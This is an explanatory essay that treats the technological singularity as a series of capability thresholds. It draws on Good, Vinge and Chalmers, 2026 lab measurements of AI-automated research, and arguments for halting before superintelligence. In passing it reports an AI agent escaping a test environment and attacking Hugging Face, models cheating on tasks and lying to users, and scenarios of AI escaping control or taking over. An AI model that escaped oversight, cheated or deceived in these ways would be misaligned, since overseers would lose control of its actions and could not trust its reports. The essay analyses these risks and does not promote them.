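# The technological singularity as a series of thresholds, and the safeguards proposed for unmodified humans

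## What the singularity means and why it is described in stages

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives change too fast for humans to predict or control. Most versions of the idea depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system that is better than its human engineers at building AI systems can design a better successor, which can then do the same. This might cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes years of progress in months or less. The expected result is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

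The singularity raises a question of survival for unmodified humans, meaning people with today's biology (no engineered genes, enhancing brain implants or transfer of the mind to a computer). Much of what protects them now is a side effect of being needed. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and AI companies need staff who can work out what a system has done and switch it off. A threshold is a level of AI capability or independence at which some protection of this kind stops working. The protections could fail years or even decades apart, so it helps to treat the singularity as a series of thresholds and ask which safeguard (a policy, an institution or a technical measure) could replace the protection lost at each one.

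### From an obituary to a forecast

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 memorial article on the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the matter one sentence, did not make clear whether he or von Neumann had used the word, and did not mention intelligent machines.

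The idea of machines overtaking people has a separate history. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines, once they began to think, would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He said that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Nobody would need to work any longer, he said, and the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

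*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which came six years later, contains the passage that nearly everyone quotes. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo pointed out that writers often omit this proviso. They also omit the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good therefore believed that people needed a machine that might not obey them. The proviso also requires people to have the machine's cooperation before they have any means of securing it.

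The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge began using "singularity" for this event in 1983. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) defined it as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and insisted that the singularity required superhuman intellect, without which there would only be a glut of new technology. He listed four routes to it: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect. Only the first is AI in the usual sense, and the last two enhance people, so on Vinge's definition altered humans could be the ones who leave unmodified humans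 behind. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

The same essay distinguishes two ways of exceeding people. Weak superhumanity is a mind of human quality that runs fast. Vinge imagined being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly, which gives the prisoner more than eleven days of thought for each second of theirs. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at a single human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. People supervising a weakly superhuman system could in principle follow each step if they had the time, but more time might not help at all with a strongly superhuman one.

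### Chalmers's argument, step by step

Good and Vinge argued quickly. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, slowed the reasoning down so that a reader could see which claim to deny. (Chalmers, a philosopher, also quoted Good's passage without the proviso.) The argument uses three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are these:

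1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He qualified every line with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

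Two arguments support the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to imitate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight ought to be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how the first AI is created. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not lead to more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not clearly extendible either, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and today's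 leading AI systems are built with it.

The third premise, Good's argument, is the riskiest. It needs what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation gained 10 percent, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence would keep rising but level off about 21 percent above where it began. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious objection of this sort, and replied that small differences in human ability already produce large differences in what people design. His example was Turing, who designed a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. The example is suggestive, but a single brilliant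 human is weak evidence of how hard the fortieth improvement would be.

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles include diminishing returns, a ceiling on intelligence near the human level, and the chance that humans are not quite clever enough to start the process. Correlation obstacles arise if the self-amplifying ability, such as programming, does not bring other abilities with it, such as solving social problems or making peace. The third group, defeaters, can be situational, such as a war or an energy shortage, or motivational. People might lose the wish to continue or actively prevent the process, and an AI+ might decline to build a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it saw no advantage in being replaced. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to stop an intelligence explosion, though far from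 certain to occur. People who want to slow or steer the process could also intervene through the defeaters.

The correlation problem is another reason to describe the singularity in stages. Chalmers showed that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only that some specific capacity amplifies itself and that a large enough increase in it brings at least some increase in other capacities people care about. Those other capacities may increase later or only slightly. An AI system could far surpass every human at writing software while still being unable to run a mine or a power station, and a single scale from AI to AI++ would hide that gap.

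### Three schools and a mathematical singularity

By the time Chalmers wrote, people were using "singularity" to mean several incompatible things. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had separated these meanings in his essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007).

The accelerating-change school, which Yudkowsky associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. In its strong form, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds better than ours will make a future different in kind. In the strong form, that future is wholly unpredictable, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level. Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school, which focuses on a feedback loop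 in which intelligence creates technology that improves intelligence. In the strong form, this process is like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims conflict. Anyone who predicts the world of 2099 by extending the historical growth in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both of the other schools. Vinge's view implies that nobody can make such a prediction, and Good's implies that progress would have become faster than the old curve long before then. The choice of school also affects how people could prepare. If progress followed a smooth curve, governments could schedule their safeguards. If there is a horizon, every safeguard has to be in place before it, because nobody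 can design for what comes after. If there is a feedback loop, the time available depends on how strong the loop is.

None of these is a singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. The clearest attempt to find one in human affairs was a paper on population that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in *Science* in November 1960. It predicted that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Brad Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* explains that they fitted a simple growth law to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958. Under ordinary exponential growth, a population doubles at fixed intervals. On von Foerster's curve, it doubles each time the time left before the final date halves. With 64 years left, the next doubling takes 32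 years, then 16, then 8, with infinitely many doublings before the end.

The date has now passed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke and that the fit had an error of five and a half years either way. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite, and reads the paper as suggesting that social or ecological limits would hold it down. The curve still stayed close for a surprisingly long time, and Willms noted that in 1994 the real population was slightly ahead of it. For 2020, however, the formula gives more than 26 billion people, while about 7.8 billion were alive. The formula had fit nineteen centuries of growth well, but it could not be used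 to predict when that growth would slow.

Later models of AI research have the same shape. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) connects them to von Foerster's prediction and notes that the modellers it builds on treat "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the equations break down. Chalmers made a similar point about a "speed explosion". If AI designers double their speed after two years, then again after one more year, then after six months, and so on, the intervals add up to four years and contain infinitely many doublings. Physics rules that out, but neither Good's argument nor Vinge's requires infinite progress, and a finite burst could still carry AI well past human control.

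### Whether small steps make a difference

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", with people amazed by each new ability and then taking it for granted. He wrote that progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this differs from a system rewriting its own code unaided. The essay draws on all three of Yudkowsky's schools. It opens by declaring humanity past the "event horizon", describes a feedback loop, and ends with a smooth exponential.

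Chalmers's argument allows decades for each stage, so it is compatible with progress in small steps, but progress in small steps is not necessarily safe. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when the default is for it not to be. The objection has force because a protection can end abruptly even while capability rises smoothly. For example, a company's AI may improve gradually, but the last person able to check its work still stops checking on a particular day.

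In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his remark and Elon Musk's agreement. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He said the singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The two sides largely agreed about what had happened but disagreed about which threshold counts as the singularity, which makes it hard to identify one decisive moment. Jackson's threshold is much higher, because self-sufficient AI, able to maintain its own power, chips and machines without human labour,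 would have to take over physical industry as well as research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a likely order in which AI automates software first and chip production last, where the delays are longest.

### Alignment and the three parts of survival

What happens once superintelligence exists may depend largely on what it values. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers, or people generally, intend. These intentions can differ, and a system could serve its owner faithfully at everyone else's expense. Altman uses the broader version, in which AI should learn and act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure was the social media feed, which is very good at holding users' attention against their own longer-term wishes.

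A powerful system could cause disaster without being hostile. Chalmers pointed out that if such a system valued scientific progress and were neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. This danger might be avoided if intelligence brought morality with it. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral, in which case an intelligence explosion might also be a "morality explosion". On David Hume's view, a mind can want anything, however rational it is. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view without being certain, which is reason enough not to rely on Kant's.

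Survival also needs defining. "Survival in current form" has three parts: staying alive, freedom from forced changes to one's body or mind, and a say in how one lives. A person can have some without the others. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and suggested considering the different ways people relate to animals. An animal in a well-run reserve is alive and unaltered but has almost no say in how it lives. A worker who keeps a home and a vote, but whom no employer will hire without a brain implant, is alive and keeps much of their say but is not free from forced changes. Forced changes can also affect the mind directly. Chalmers warned of a superintelligence that fulfils human values by changing them, after which people would be alive and satisfied and would report having all the say they wanted. The parts can also conflict, as when a community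 chooses to refuse medicine that would keep its members alive.

Chalmers saw four possible outcomes for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps with one side living in a virtual world. They might run their own affairs but have no influence on anything outside. Under inferiority, people share a world with systems that far outmatch them. Under integration, which Chalmers preferred, people become superintelligent themselves, which in the long run would probably require giving up the biological brain. So only isolation and inferiority leave anyone living with today's biology. People who are less able than the machines could still have a say, since people regularly employ, outvote and sue others who are cleverer than they are. But those cleverer people are still human, and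 Chalmers's AI++ is roughly as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

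## The thresholds, and which have been crossed by late 2026

People can employ, outvote or switch off something smarter than themselves only while certain practical conditions hold, such as that it depends on their work. The seven thresholds below are the points where those conditions change. By mid-2026, AI was writing most of the code at some leading AI developers. It already beat skilled humans at particular research tasks, but it was not yet doing most of those developers' research without close human involvement, and it had not reached any threshold further down the list.

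| Threshold | Definition | Possible test | Protection that people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI writes most code | AI writes more than half of the code that its developers put into use | Count the share of accepted code that AI wrote | Engineers who understand a program because they wrote it |
| 2. AI does most AI research | AI carries out more than half of the research work, while people set goals and supervise | Outside auditors sample tasks and count those in which people only supervised | Staff who are close enough to the work to notice that something is wrong |
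| 3. AI does all AI research | No step in building a better model needs a person | Send the research staff away for three months and see whether progress slows | The developers' ability to stop progress by stopping work |
| 4. AI exceeds the best researchers | AI makes better research decisions than the best people, as well as faster ones | Run AI and human research plans side by side and compare the results | Human experts who can tell whether a new design is sound |
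| 5. Superintelligence | AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work | In nearly every field, experts working with AI do no better than AI alone | The ability to out-think AI, or whoever controls it |
| 6. Self-sufficient AI | AI could maintain its own power, chips and machines without human labour | Run a power station, a chip plant and a data centre for years, repairs and spare parts included, with no human workers | AI's need for people |
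| 7. Industry that expands without human labour | Robots and factories build more robots and factories, starting from raw materials | Output keeps doubling while human working hours stay at zero | The limit that human labour sets on how fast AI can take up land, energy and materials |

Full automation of AI research would remove one protection, the researchers' ability to hold up work they consider dangerous by refusing to do it. If a company's researchers come to believe their next model is dangerous while they still do a necessary part of the work, they can refuse to continue, and the company has to persuade or replace them. Once AI does all of the research, a walkout would have no effect. Someone would have to turn off the computers to stop progress, which managers and governments could still do.

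Self-sufficiency removes a broader protection. Today an AI system that somehow killed or disabled everyone would stop running, because nobody would repair the power lines. Even a hostile system therefore has a reason to spare the electricians, miners and chip engineers it needs, but that reason doesn't extend to anyone else.

### Where the list comes from

The thresholds for research and superintelligence follow *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. Its takeoff forecast has four milestones, all concerning intellectual ability: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher, and artificial superintelligence. The physical thresholds draw more on Forethought's sequence, which runs from software through chip design to chip production. A companion essay, *The Industrial Explosion*, extends this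 sequence to the rest of the economy, where AI first directs human workers and robots later replace them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and others have written about self-sufficient AI as a separate milestone.

These sources do not agree on a single order. In *AI 2027*, the milestone after the superhuman coder is a system that can do the best researcher's job, so full automation and superhuman research arrive at about the same time. But either could come first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. A workforce that large might do all of the research even if no single system had better ideas than the best human. Alternatively,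 AI might have better ideas than anyone but still need people for some difficult step, such as deciding which results to trust.

The position of self-sufficiency in the order is even less certain. Forethought puts physical industry last, but humans run power stations without being superintelligent, and many AI systems of ordinary ability might do the same with good enough robots. Industry could also expand very fast before either physical threshold if AI told human workers what to build. People would then still have jobs, and AI would still need them, but they might have little say over what they built.

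Researchers mostly describe a gradual path. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 17 of whom described roughly the same three stages. AI first speeds up people's research, then handles parts of it while people set the overall direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth after that. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the study sought out people who had already worked on the subject. Still, the first two stages fairly describe what AI companies have reported since.

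### Code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the AI company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code accepted into its working codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80 percent figure may be an underestimate, because the company's tracking has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90 percent or more if it includes scripts and experimental code.

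The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The increase in volume does show why people are losing touch with the code. One employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Human review has become a bottleneck, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, so it is a useful addition to human review but would be a poor replacement for it.

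Google's figures appear to contradict Anthropic's because the two companies measured different things. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that about 88 percent of code changes at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. An engineer who asks Claude for a function, rejects the first attempt and accepts the second has steered the work without writing any code. AI can therefore write most of the code, as it does at both companies, even when most changes need human help.

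The laboratory's public account shifted soon afterwards, when its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality and pace of its recent models. But Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own. His account is compatible with the 88 percent, since AI can contribute a great deal to a process that people still have to guide.

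### How much of the research AI does

The most direct figure for research comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which the company rated its own work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

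The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, described how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated each one was. In August, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did none of the measured work entirely alone. Chan and colleagues put the share that needed only high-level supervision at 1 percent in March, so it had grown by about 25 percentage points in five months.

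The level is less certain than the direction. A model may grade its own work generously, and the share of work done by AI does not show whether people still do the most important part. On the test in the table, Anthropic had not crossed the threshold for most research, because 26 percent is well short of half. It would have crossed long before under a looser test that counted any task where AI was a real collaborator.

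OpenAI's figures show the same gap between how much AI is used and how far it can work alone. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI system running. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. Agents now account for most of the hours worked, but hours don't measure useful output. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

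OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to the same document, several teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could bring a failing experiment, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. This is probably good for productivity, but it also means that fewer people see one another's problems.

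Employees' estimates of their own productivity are a poor substitute for these measurements. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research employees gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research was more doubtful in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A survey by METR (2026) suggests one reason for doubt. Respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, and METR thought even those answers might be too high.

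Outsiders cannot yet determine whether a company has fully automated its AI research and development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that progress had sped up markedly. Anthropic let the evaluators see a great deal of internal data, but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as they would with any claim that a company had, or had not, reached full automation.

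The share of AI-led research could rise quickly from here. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on a short, very steep rise. The tasks that people still do may be the hardest for AI, in which case the last quarter of the work would take longer to automate than the first.

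### Tests of research judgement

The work left to humans is mostly judgement about which problem to work on, which result to believe, and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic tried to measure part of this using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems. Its staff found 129 moments when the researcher took an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that moment, and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

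The test used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than a researcher. Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. If the 64 and 20 percent rates held for all research decisions of the two kinds, the model would do better on most decisions only if the researcher went wrong more than two thirds of the time. Few competent researchers go wrong that often. The result shows improvement on a fixed set of hard cases and suggests that a model could already be useful as a second opinion, but it doesn't show that a company should let the model decide.

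AI does far better when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so these results don't imply that real training will become 52 times faster, but the models and the human are compared on the same task.

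In a more ambitious experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

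This last failure matters more than the 97 percent. An agent trying to raise a score may use any method that works, so someone still has to check whether the score measures anything meaningful. The threshold of exceeding the best researchers describes the point at which AI would do this better than people, and humans would lose their independent check on the research.

### One field at a time

AI has gone further in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI that month, reports that he found the proof with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The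 communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A human still had a part in the work. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

In its August ratings, three months earlier, Anthropic had found no part of its AI research that Claude could do entirely alone. A company can therefore have a model that helps settle the most famous question in mathematics and still need people to run its own experiments. Chan and colleagues had already written that AI might become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it did so generally, which would give society more time to respond.

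Their discussion of training data suggests why mathematics would come early. A model can attempt a proof, have a computer check it and learn from the result without waiting for anyone. AI research offers some of the same advantages, because an agent can change a program and immediately see whether it runs faster. Biology offers fewer, because cells take time to grow and experiments give noisy results. The Riemann hypothesis was also already set as a target, so AI didn't have to choose one, which is the part of research it is worst at.

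The extra time still carries danger, because protections can fail in one field while they hold in others. In the first weeks of a programme called Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software, according to Anthropic. That software had been secure partly because its flaws were hard to find. The main difficulty now is fixing them quickly enough, and this shift came well before any system was superintelligent.

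### Robots, chip factories and power grids

Physical independence is much further away. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The company reports that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That rate is impressive for a real factory but low for a long job. A robot that had to complete 20 such steps in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, would succeed only about 44 percent of the time. Robots can often try again, though, and for now people deal with anything they drop.

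General-purpose language models can control robots too, though less reliably. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published the same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation leaves out worn joints, poor lighting and most of the other things that go wrong in a workshop. But these models were not built to control robots, so the skill may improve as a by-product of general progress.

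Neither result comes close to meeting the test for self-sufficiency. Packing parts is one job in a factory that depends on thousands of suppliers, and the computers that run AI depend on an unusually difficult supply chain. The most advanced chips need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which buys components from many others. The data centres need electricity, and the grid needs crews who can replace a transformer or reach a fallen line in bad weather. An AI system would have to manage all of this and also maintain the robots that do the repairs.

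Anthropic lists chip production and grid expansion among the things that might hold back AI progress in general, however intelligent the models become. Chan and colleagues add that hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction, while software improvements can feed back into AI research almost at once. Better designs could shorten the wait, and AI might direct human builders more efficiently than human managers do. Even so, a system that became superintelligent soon would probably depend on human workers for some time.

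An AI agent that escapes its operators is not necessarily independent of humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had got out of their test environment, and Chan and colleagues warn that more capable ones might set up lasting networks beyond their operators' reach. Such a network could be very hard to remove, but it would still run on machines that people power and repair. People would keep some control over it, provided they could find the machines and were willing to shut down everything else running on them too.

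### If capability is too uneven for one order

AI improves at different tasks at very different rates, which makes the list of thresholds harder to use. The model that made training code run 52 times faster belonged to a group that rarely improved on a researcher's good decision. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days. Today's systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. If abilities are this uneven, AI might exceed the best researchers in nine respects out of ten and never do all of their work. Robots might run a mine before any model could choose a good research problem. A government that waited for the thresholds to be crossed in order could miss one that was crossed early.

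The objection is right about the single order, but part of the order follows logically. AI cannot do all AI research without doing most of it. Industry cannot keep expanding without human labour unless machines can also maintain what they have built. A system that far exceeded the best humans in nearly all intellectual work would almost certainly exceed them at AI research. The software thresholds are placed before the physical ones only because robots and factories currently lag behind, and new evidence could change that.

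Uneven progress may also preserve people's power to halt AI research by refusing to work for longer than a smooth rise would. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If people had to do 5 percent of the research at their old pace, research could go at most 20 times faster, however quick the AI was, and those people could still stop it. But a company that once needed the cooperation of a thousand researchers might need only a dozen, whom it could choose for their loyalty or pay enough to stay.

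The thresholds are therefore better treated as separate questions than as a sequence. To find out whether a developer's staff can still stop a project, a government needs to know which tasks still require a person, how many people can do them, and what would happen to the project if those people stopped working. It does not have to decide whether the company's AI is superintelligent or better than the best researchers.

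## The case for stopping before superintelligence

People who want to stop AI development before superintelligence argue that no known safeguard would work once it exists, so the only reliable safeguard is not to build it. A system far more capable than its overseers could get round their checks, and nobody could then correct the mistake. On this view, governments would have to act while developers still need huge numbers of chips that outsiders can find and count.

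Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known case for stopping in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They begin with how developers make AI. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until it scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the system's aims from those weights or write new aims into them. A system may therefore behave well throughout training and still have a goal its developers never intended. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who had many children, but their descendants invented contraception.

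Developers can correct a weak system when it misbehaves. They would get only one attempt with a superintelligence, because a system that could defeat all of humanity, and had reason to, would not let them try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair once it has left.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that users can still trick leading models into giving answers their developers try to block, and that models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite the developers' efforts. Those failures show that training is imprecise, but they fall well short of showing that everyone would die, as the book's title claims. The policy case doesn't require that certainty. Scher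 and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task.

A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that a treaty is the right remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies two of the book's claims that Yudkowsky and Soares defend much less fully than the rest: that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now.

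The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The organisers' polling found 64 percent agreement and 5 percent support for the status quo, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Both conditions must be met, so neither scientific consensus nor public support would be enough to lift the ban on its own. The statement doesn't define how much agreement would count as consensus, or who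 would measure it.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Even a superintelligence that tried to obey might be beyond anyone's control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, imagines a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster. The executive could not keep up, and a superintelligence would be more sophisticated as well as faster. Aguirre compares the owner of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might require the company to do what the fern wants, but the fern could not understand what the company did or stop anyone from rewriting the bylaws.

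Aguirre uses the same analogy to argue against plans in which each AI system aligns the next. Suppose the fern charms a six-year-old, who writes instructions for a seven-year-old, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover may seem to work, but the company serves the fern only as far as its executives happen to care about ferns.

The formal support for this claim is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many ways of responding as the thing it controls has ways of varying. Aguirre says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than ordinary mathematics. The law also concerns full control, while people might need to secure only a few outcomes, such as staying alive. The fern comparison is weaker evidence that they could not do so.

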